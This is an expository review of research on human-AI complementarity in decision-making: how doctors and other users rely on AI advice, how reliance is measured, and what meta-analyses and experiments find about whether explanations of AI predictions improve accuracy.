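Across 10,000 patients, an AI that is 80% accurate gives 8,000 right answers and 2,000 wrong ones. A doctor who follows 95% of the right advice and overrides 40% of the wrong advice makes 7,600 + 800 = 8,400 correct decisions, so the pair is 84% accurate.

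Now suppose the software adds a persuasive explanation. The doctor follows 99% of the right advice but overrides only 15% of the wrong advice, which gives 7,920 + 300 = 8,220 correct decisions. The doctor agrees with the AI more often than before, and 180 more patients get a wrong decision.

| AI's accuracy (q) | Right advice followed (c) | Wrong advice overridden (o) | Doctor agrees with AI | Accuracy of the pair |
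|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 40% | 88% | 84% |
| 80% | 99% | 15% | 96.2% | 82.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 40% | 93.25% | 92.25% |
| 95% | 99% | 15% | 98.3% | 94.8% |

At 82.2%, the pair still beats the AI alone, so a study that made only this comparison would miss the harm the explanation did. With an AI that is 95% accurate, the same change in behaviour improves decisions, because there is much less wrong advice to catch. The effect switches from harmful to helpful at an AI accuracy of about 86%. A hospital that has tested an explanation with one model therefore cannot assume it will have the same effect after the model is upgraded.

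*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula to show what happens when people cannot tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is 70% accurate and a doctor follows 70% of its advice, chosen at random, the final decision is right only 58% of the time. Such a doctor does best by always following the AI, and so can never be more accurate than it.

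Complementarity also requires the pair to decide better than the person alone. If the doctor in the first row would have been right 86% of the time without the AI, its advice has made their decisions worse. In most experiments, however, the pair does better than the person but not better than the AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies report better decisions with AI mainly because the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could have improved just by always following it.

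With more than two options, a person who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which two people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always recognize when the AI is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. If one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, they reach 82% and 55% with the AI. They handle the advice equally well, so the difference in their final accuracy comes entirely from their own skill.

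### What changes as the AI improves

The condition for beating the AI can also be written as a ratio:

o / (1 − c) > q / (1 − q)

The left side is the rate at which the doctor overrides wrong advice divided by the rate at which the doctor overrides right advice. For the doctor who overrides 40% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice, it is 8. This doctor improves the results of any AI that is less than about 89% accurate and worsens the results of a more accurate one.

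| AI's accuracy | Times more likely the doctor must be to override wrong advice than right advice | Most right advice the doctor can reject, if they override 40% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 17% |
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

The doctor's judgement is the same in every row, but in practice it may get worse as the AI improves. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to rely too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones.

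*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of people who do not account for how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. A weak AI can make their decisions worse because they misuse its advice, and a strong enough AI does better without them. The two can decide better together only if there is a range of AI ability in which the AI is good enough to help but not good enough to do better alone. This range narrows as the person and the AI rely on more of the same information, and it can disappear.

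These results concern averages, and a doctor can still add a lot in cases where the AI is weak. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate overall but 70% accurate for patients with lung scars. If the doctor overrides 40% of its wrong advice and 5% of its right advice in this group, accuracy rises from 70% to 78.5%. The same doctor would do better to accept the advice for nearly everyone else. As models improve, people will add accuracy less through general judgement and more by recognising cases the model handles badly. A hospital may also keep a doctor in charge for accountability, but this does not necessarily make the decisions more accurate.

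### Where complementarity comes from

A doctor can improve on an AI's advice by using information the model lacks. The patient may look much sicker than the laboratory results suggest, or mention a symptom that nobody has recorded. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure. It is usually accurate, but experienced photographers override it in snow because they know it fails there.

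*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) simulated people and models that see different inputs. When the two shared few inputs, more of the gain from deciding together came from combining their judgements on each case. When they shared many, more came from relying on the person for some cases and the model for others.

A person and a model can also decide better together when they have the same information but make different mistakes. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, note that AI systems check consistently but can fail with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. People are better at reflecting on whether a conclusion makes sense, but miss routine errors when they are tired.

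An invented example shows how much depends on whether the mistakes overlap. Out of 100 patients, an AI is right about 80 and a doctor, working alone, is right about 75. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60 | 20 |
| AI wrong | 15 | 5 |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 35 patients. If the doctor could always tell whose answer was right, the pair would be right about 95 patients. If instead the doctor was wrong about every patient the AI was wrong about, the pair could be right about at most 80, even if the doctor always chose correctly between their answers.

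In practice, nobody can resolve every disagreement correctly. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) examined how much a statistical combination can gain. In the study, 145 people and five neural networks sorted 4,800 distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. The people rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Software then combined the answers of a person and a network, two people, or two networks, taking into account the confidence attached to each answer.

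The answers and confidence of a person and a network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. This lower correlation gave mixed pairs an advantage, so adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even if the network was less accurate than the person.

But the advantage has limits. In the researchers' model, the accuracy of a mixed pair rises with a quantity r, where:

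r² = (h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²)

Here h and m are the signal strengths of the person and the network, meaning how far the right answer tends to stand out from random variation in their judgements, and ρ is the correlation between those judgements. For two people whose judgements have correlation ρ′, r² = 2h² / (1 + ρ′). The same formula applies to two networks, with m in place of h.

Steyvers and colleagues counted a mixed pair of one person and one network as complementary only if it beat both two people and two networks. The test is demanding but fair, since a hospital could ask a second doctor instead of buying an AI. If the person is too far behind the network in skill, a second network is more useful than the person. To illustrate the limits, they used correlations between judgements of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. By their formula, a mixed pair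 is then complementary only if the person's signal is at least 72% as strong as the network's and the network's is at least 79% as strong as the person's. If the person's and network's judgements were uncorrelated, these minimums would still be 41% and 48%.

On the experiment's most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the software used only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used both sides' confidence and corrected for each side's typical mistakes. A doctor who sees only "pneumonia" on the screen has no such information for deciding when to defer to the AI. But a doctor can look at the X-ray again or order another test, which the software could not do.

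Distorted photographs may be an unusually favourable case, because people and neural networks process images differently. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that current models do not naturally meet the conditions for complementarity on a range of real forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make a model's errors differ from people's had little effect, and the paper suggests that developers may have to intervene during training.

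### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out how advice affects decisions, most researchers ask for an answer before and after people see it. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence of this kind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible results when only one of the two is right at first:

| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps their answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
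|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |

Researchers summarise these results in two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the top row in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the bottom row in which the person keeps their answer. Someone who relied on the AI only when they should, and always when they should, would score 100% on both.

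Suppose the doctor in the earlier example, who disagreed with the AI about 35 patients, switches for 15 of the 20 patients the AI was right about. For the 15 patients the doctor was right about, they keep their own answer in six cases. They do not change their mind when they and the AI agree. Common measures then give quite different impressions of the same doctor:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
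| Final decisions that are right | 81% |
| Final decisions that match the AI's advice | 89% |
| Disagreements in which the doctor switches | 69% |
| Wrong advice in the final decision | 70% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% |

The pair achieved complementarity, since its 81% is better than the doctor's 75% and the AI's 80%. Yet the doctor gave up a right answer in nine of the 15 cases where they had one. Appropriate reliance and complementarity are therefore different goals, and a pair can achieve complementarity with fairly poor reliance.

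How often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer shows how much they rely on it, but not whether the advice they followed was right. Final accuracy can be the same even when reliance changes in opposite directions. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations for an AI that is 70% accurate, each of which raises people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first reduces the share of advice people follow from 50% to 30%, and all the advice they follow is right. The second increases it to 90%, and all the advice they override is right.

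The traditional measure of overreliance counts cases where the final decision matches wrong advice. In the example, there were 14 such patients, but the doctor had already made the same mistake about five of them before seeing the advice. Relative self-reliance leaves those five out because there was no disagreement to resolve. It therefore does not capture any harm the AI does by confirming a mistake the doctor might otherwise have reconsidered.

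Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also creates difficulties. Many workplaces show the advice from the start, and people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Researchers also have few mistakes to study when the AI is accurate. In a test with 100 cases, an AI that is 95% accurate is wrong five times, so one decision can change the measured rate of overreliance by 20 percentage points.

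Fok and Weld's more basic objection is that these measures grade people by outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong, the usual definition counts this as inappropriate reliance. Fok and Weld instead propose "strategy-graded" reliance, in which following the AI is appropriate whenever it is more likely to be right than the person.

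It is fairer to judge a doctor by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, than by the outcome, which they cannot know in advance. This is harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how likely each was to be right about that kind of case. If they use only overall accuracy, the rule is to follow whichever is better on average, which can never produce complementarity, where the pair does better than either alone. The pair's accuracy also becomes known only afterwards. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that complementarity cannot be measured while people are making the decisions. A lender who never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid may not be able to measure it at all.

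### The value of information

Researchers can calculate how much an explanation could improve decisions before testing whether it does. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, do this by imagining an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how likely a disease is given any set of findings and always chooses the best action. No real doctor with the same information could do better on average.

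The main example is a doctor who has to decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, because the patient then had an unnecessary invasive procedure. Not ordering a biopsy scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1. If that amount is 0.5, the ideal reasoner orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. With no other information, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, which scores 0.5 on average. Suppose an X-ray then divides the patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of disease and one with a 10% chance. The ideal reasoner orders biopsies for everyone in the high-risk group and nobody in the low-risk group. The average score is 0.7 in the high-risk group and 0.5 in the low-risk group. The overall average is 0.6, so the value of the X-ray is 0.1.

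In general, the value of information V is:

Δ = R(V) − R(nothing)

R is the ideal reasoner's average score. Information has value only if it can change an action. If the two groups had a 45% and a 35% chance of disease, the X-ray would still help estimate a patient's risk, but it would have no value for this decision because the best choice for everyone would still be no biopsy.

### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner

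Guo and colleagues prove that if an ideal reasoner already has the model's inputs and its prediction, an explanation computed from them has no value. Suppose someone claims to have a better strategy that uses the explanation. The ideal reasoner can work out the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, then follow the same strategy, so receiving it cannot raise the best possible score. Receiving it cannot lower the best score either, because the reasoner can ignore it. The best score must therefore be the same with and without the explanation. In symbols, for inputs X, prediction Ŷ and explanation Z:

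R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

By the same argument, a reasoner who has all the inputs and knows exactly how they relate to the disease gains nothing from the model's prediction.

Real doctors benefit from predictions because they are not ideal reasoners. They have not seen hundreds of thousands of X-rays with known outcomes, and they cannot weigh 30 laboratory values in their heads. The result means that explanations, too, can help only by easing these human limits. It applies only when the doctor has all of the model's inputs. If the software points out an old test result that the doctor has not read, the doctor learns something new about the patient.

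Guo and colleagues describe how explanations could help people with different limitations. Some people miss part of the evidence, as when a tired doctor overlooks a faint shadow, and an explanation may be easier to take in than the full image. Others understand the evidence but make mistakes in acting on it, and an explanation may help them judge whether the prediction is correct. People who know nothing about the task or the model have no basis for judging an explanation, so they need something more direct instead, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

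The researchers applied the method to American hospital records and chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart dysfunction. When the score for no biopsy was 0.5, making the best use of the patient data raised the score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. In their analysis, better use of the data could add no more than this, whatever explanation the doctor received. LIME, SHAP and similar past cases contained much less information when the reasoner saw only the explanation, though the similar cases contained more than LIME or SHAP.

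An explanation could therefore have helped, but the study does not show that any would. The "doctor's" decisions in this example came from rules that the researchers applied to radiology reports, so they do not show what real doctors miss. The figure also depends on the score for no biopsy, which the researchers chose for demonstration, and on how they grouped similar X-rays to make the calculation possible.

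Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, but they may have made people more willing to follow the AI, which was much better at the task than the people were. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that people learned anything from an explanation.

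### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves individual decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze where a person has to say whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI says only "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze, which may take a long time. If it also draws the route, the person can quickly follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

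This could produce complementarity even if the AI is less accurate than the person, because the person accepts the routes that work and spends time only on the other mazes. In the formula, a good check raises both c and o, whereas a persuasive explanation raises c but lowers o. The check can confirm that a maze has a solution, but a route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has none.

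A small change to the task can make the same explanation much less useful. Suppose the person has to say which of three exits is closest. A route to the AI's chosen exit does not help much, because one of the others might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that the AI would have to draw the shortest route to each exit.

Some medical explanations make an AI's answer easy to check, as a marked route does for a maze. If a doctor has overlooked a small fracture, a box around it may be enough for them to see it. But a heatmap over a cloudy area of lung does not show whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure, since both can look cloudy. A list of the factors behind a defendant's risk score offers even less to check, because nobody can know today whether the person will reoffend next year.

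An explanation that doesn't let a person verify the AI's answer might still expose a mistake. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. A model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. For example, it might highlight the praise in a film review that ends by calling the film terrible. It can also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices may then reject the answer. Even if they don't reject it, they still have to solve the problem themselves.

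On this account, faithfulness matters less for a single decision. If a box on the image shows the doctor a real fracture, it does not matter whether the model used that part of the image. Faithfulness still matters to a developer who wants to know whether the model will work at another hospital.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people and AI together beat either alone. People and AI together also beat either alone in three of the other 24 tasks, but they did about as well in those three without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available, and the five tasks they put in that group were mostly puzzles and questions with factual answers.

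Guo and colleagues dispute that verification is necessary. They argue that an explanation can be useful if it tends to look different when the model is wrong, even if it doesn't establish the right answer. The Michigan heatmap that highlighted bone, for example, was a reason to doubt the rating. The objection is sound, and Fok and Weld themselves allow that an explanation can sometimes reveal a serious flaw. But the doctor has to know which heatmaps tend to accompany wrong ratings, and doctors who rarely learn the outcome have little chance to find out. Verification requires only enough knowledge of the task to recognise a right answer, not experience with the model.

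### The effort of checking

People may not check an AI's answer even when they could. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who also used mazes, explain this overreliance as a choice. In Raees and Papangelis's summary, people weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes. They are less likely to accept wrong advice about an email to their boss than about whether a tweet is positive, because a mistake in the email matters more.

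A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose checking never leads the doctor to reject right advice. It is then worth the effort if:

(1 − q) × o × B > k

B is the benefit of avoiding a wrong decision, k is the effort of checking, and o is now the share of wrong advice that a check would catch. Suppose a wrong decision creates 50 minutes of extra work for the doctor later, and checking catches 40% of errors. With an AI that is 80% accurate, a check saves four minutes of that work on average. With one that is 95% accurate, it saves only one minute. If a check takes three minutes, checking saves the doctor time overall only with the less accurate AI.

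On this view, overreliance can be a sensible use of the doctor's time rather than laziness or a failure to understand the AI. The patient may see it differently, since their life could be at stake, while the doctor has to spend the time and effort on checking. Hospitals can make checks more likely by giving doctors more time or by changing the software to prompt them to think before accepting an answer.

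An explanation can also change the calculation by reducing k. If it cuts the check from three minutes to 30 seconds, checking becomes worthwhile even with the better AI. This would explain why explanations helped only on harder tasks in DARPA's studies, since easy tasks are already quick to check. A chart of 20 SHAP values could have the opposite effect. If the doctor needs four minutes to interpret it, rereading the X-ray would be quicker.

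## What experiments across many tasks found

An explanation might help people check an AI's advice, or it might only make wrong advice more persuasive. Researchers have tested this with thousands of people, many of them paid online workers, using tasks such as judging reviews, images, borrowers and house prices.

### What to compare with what

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to three groups that all work through the same cases. One group gets no help, a second sees the AI's prediction, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation.

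Suppose people decide 70% of cases correctly with no help, 78% with the AI's prediction alone, and 79% with the prediction and an explanation. A company selling the software could truthfully advertise a gain of nine percentage points, even though the explanation added only one. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers have to compare the two groups that saw the prediction.

Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) used this design in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Seeing the AI's prediction tended to make participants more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that an explanation made a further difference. Participants could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, and explanations did not significantly change this ability.

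Experiments measure performance in different ways, so researchers who pool them convert each result to a standardised effect size:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / spread of individual scores

If participants' scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around their group's average, an effect size of 0.2 means two more correct decisions per 100 cases.

Single experiments are usually too small to detect effects of this size. With 100 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4. Detecting an effect of 0.1 with the same probability would take about 1,600 people per group. One experiment that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the explanation did nothing. Meta-analyses matter here because they pool many experiments.

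### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, so they could test for complementarity.

People with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only accuracy mattered, using the better of the two alone would have been better on average than combining them.

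The average conceals a reversal. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
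| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI misidentified 27 of every 100 birds. Participants' final answers were 17 percentage points more accurate than the AI's, so they must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 mistakes. On the hotel reviews, participants changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A weaker AI could produce the same pattern without any difference in judgement, because it leaves more mistakes for people to correct. But the AI was equally accurate on both of these tasks, so the difference here seems to come from the people.

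The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of people working with generative AI and extract the results. In the October 2026 update, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53, across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Only 171 of those effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. On these, people with AI fell short of either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the results agree with those of the earlier analysis, although the two share almost no studies.

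Neither analysis is a good test of explanations, because both compare experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. In the 2024 analysis, results with and without explanations differed by no more than chance could produce. In the 2026 update, experiments with explanations had larger gains over people alone. A better test randomly assigns people within the same experiment to see an explanation or not.

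### How much an explanation adds

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled comparisons of this kind from 27 papers, all using tasks with right and wrong answers. People who saw AI advice with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76). They outperformed people who saw AI advice without an explanation by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), in a comparison with about 7,700 participants. Most of the benefit clearly came from the predictions, although the difference between the two figures is only approximate because they come from partly different experiments.

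An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) covered only nine papers. According to Haag, it found a similarly small effect of explanations, which was not statistically significant.

Haag also graded each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Typical problems were unclear methods of assigning people to groups, excluding participants after assignment, and reporting results without a plan fixed in advance. The studies with more of these problems reported larger benefits from explanations. The last two columns below translate the effects into plainer terms, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and typically vary by 10 points:

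| Comparison | Effect size | Share of the other group that an average participant outscores | Extra right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 70% | 5.2 |
| Explained against unexplained AI, all studies | 0.09 | 54% | 0.9 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | 52% | 0.5 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 54% | 1.1 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 61% | 2.8 |

In the studies at low risk of bias, the average participant who saw explanations outscored 52% of those who did not, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. The interval for the effect in those studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, or from slightly under half a right decision lost per 100 to 1.4 gained. Only four studies were at high risk of bias, but leaving them out lowers the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

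An extra half a correct decision per 100 would still be worth having if it carried over to hospitals, where it would mean 50 more correct decisions for every 10,000 patients. But doctors also have to spend time reading the explanations, and Haag's analysis measures only accuracy.

The type of explanation made no reliable difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and chance could easily produce differences this large. The types may still differ in usefulness, since the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21.

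Haag thinks whether explanations help or hinder depends on how well they suit the task. The analysis includes experiments showing both effects. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged whether a meal's fat content was above a threshold, and they caught more of the AI's mistakes when it showed them similar meals. In one by Bauer and colleagues, people decided whether a borrower would repay, and feature attributions sometimes led them to rely too much on wrong predictions.

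However, large effects in either direction seem uncommon. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the share of variation between studies that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%, while the average effect hardly changed. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, so Haag may still be right about suitability. But a hospital that expects a large benefit from explanations would need evidence from its own task.

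Some comparison groups in the meta-analysis saw the AI's confidence as well as its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. An explanation may look more useful when it is compared against the prediction alone.

### More trust in right and wrong advice alike

An average effect near zero can hide larger effects that cancel out, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) found in experiments with 1,626 participants. In earlier studies the AI was usually far more accurate than the people, so the researchers chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

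Participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the software highlighted the words LIME identified as most important to the prediction. For the test questions, it showed short arguments written by a person. Participants learned the right answer after each review and could earn a bonus by doing better than the AI.

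On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88%. On all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations never significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

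The results changed when the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Participants were no more accurate with better explanations, in which a person instead of the software chose the passages to highlight in the reviews. But they liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw one version of these explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

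The AI's confidence figure was already a good guide to where its mistakes were, so highlighted words could add little. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews were in the half where it was less confident. A participant who took more care over that half would have given extra attention to nearly all the mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues tried to build on this by having the AI highlight the evidence for both answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so participants who became generally more suspicious could easily lose as much accuracy by rejecting correct answers as they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

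Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong on this task, explaining its answer made people about 5% more accurate than showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews, so participants learned to rely on it less.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked at why explanations might have opposing effects. They asked 200 people to decide whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and showed half of them SHAP explanations of the AI's advice. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce mistakes that people could identify.

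People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. This perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with more such mistakes. There was no comparable pattern for right advice.

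The study assigned explanations at random but only measured trust and the sense of responsibility. Participants also rated both after finishing the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have reported trusting it because they had followed it. The study supports the idea that explanations can help people scrutinise advice while making them less inclined to do so, but it does not prove that this led to the wrong decisions.

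### A fully visible model and a flat with three bathrooms

The highlighted words in Bansal's experiments may not have been faithful to the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using a linear model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the model's help. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any differences between the groups must have come from how the model was presented.

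People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they evidently understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. Bansal and colleagues list the average errors as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

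The researchers also tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had, so the model's price for a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Anyone looking at the formula could see why, yet people who saw it stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The result was the same in another experiment with prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the United States.

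Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Two results fit this explanation. In their last experiment, they told some participants that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they had to estimate each price before seeing the model.

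DARPA's programme assumed that people who understood a system better would rely on it appropriately. Here, people understood the system better but did not rely on it more appropriately. The explanation was perfectly faithful, so unfaithfulness cannot account for the result.

Caruana's team found a dangerous mistake by reading an interpretable model, but they were studying its graph for asthma as developers, not making a decision about a patient. The participants in the flat experiments had to judge one case after another, and most probably knew little about New York property. Doctors might do better when judging patients. Still, a hospital that accepts a less accurate model because it expects doctors to read it and catch more of its mistakes needs to check whether they actually catch more.

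### Whether participants had a chance to learn

Some of these disappointing results may come from how researchers design experiments. People usually learn whether to trust an adviser by finding out when the adviser was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn this way. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers gave outcome feedback.

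Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. Positive figures mean that people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone:

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback made no detectable difference among experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

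This makes sense, since a doctor would learn from feedback which heatmaps tend to accompany wrong ratings. People may have learned this way in Bansal's experiment with book reviews. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with published case-by-case results, and found that people gradually learned to follow a better AI if they had informative signals.

But the evidence is limited. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and that estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the experiments that gave it may have differed from the others in other ways. The direction of the result held when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics one at a time, but a combination of them, or something nobody recorded, could still explain it.

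The individual experiments give another reason for caution. The supplement to Berger and colleagues' paper lists only four studies that gave feedback and tested explanations. Two of them, by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and Marusich, compared explained and unexplained AI directly, and neither found a reliable benefit from explanations. Bansal's participants also beat the AI when they saw only its confidence, on cases the researchers had chosen to make complementarity possible. Some of the +0.30 may therefore reflect the choice of cases rather than anything people learned from explanations.

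An experiment with four groups could settle the question. All would see the AI's advice, one with an explanation, one with feedback, one with both and one with neither. If Berger and colleagues are right, an explanation should help more when people also get feedback.

A positive result would apply most directly to work where people learn outcomes quickly and reliably, which they don't in most lending and court decisions. Berger and colleagues caution that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

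### Tasks that even an ideal participant could not solve

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that before researchers blame people for deciding badly, they should make sure a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided.

In one of their examples, a participant has to decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed. The AI predicts that the flight will be on time, but 10% of flights with that prediction are delayed. If the participant loses 100 points for booking a delayed flight and 20 for not booking, they should book, because the expected loss from booking is only 10 points. If a delay loses them 300 points, the expected loss is 30 and they should not book. A participant who doesn't know how often the AI is wrong, or how the researchers will score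 a delay, has to guess.

Like Fok and Weld, Hullman and colleagues object to judging people's decisions by their outcomes. Taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one experimental condition.

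This criticism weakens claims that people are biased or irrational more than it weakens comparisons between randomly assigned groups. If two groups get equally vague instructions and the group given explanations is no more accurate, the explanations did not help under those instructions, whatever the ideal decision was.

Vague instructions can still hide a benefit. If participants guess differently about what the researchers want, their scores will vary more, which shrinks the standardised effect size. A gain of two percentage points is an effect of 0.2 if scores typically vary by 10 points, but only 0.1 if they vary by 20. People may also need to know how often the AI is wrong to use an explanation well. Clearer experiments might therefore find a larger effect than Haag's 0.09, though the studies with the fewest methodological problems have so far found a smaller one.

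## Explanations written by language models

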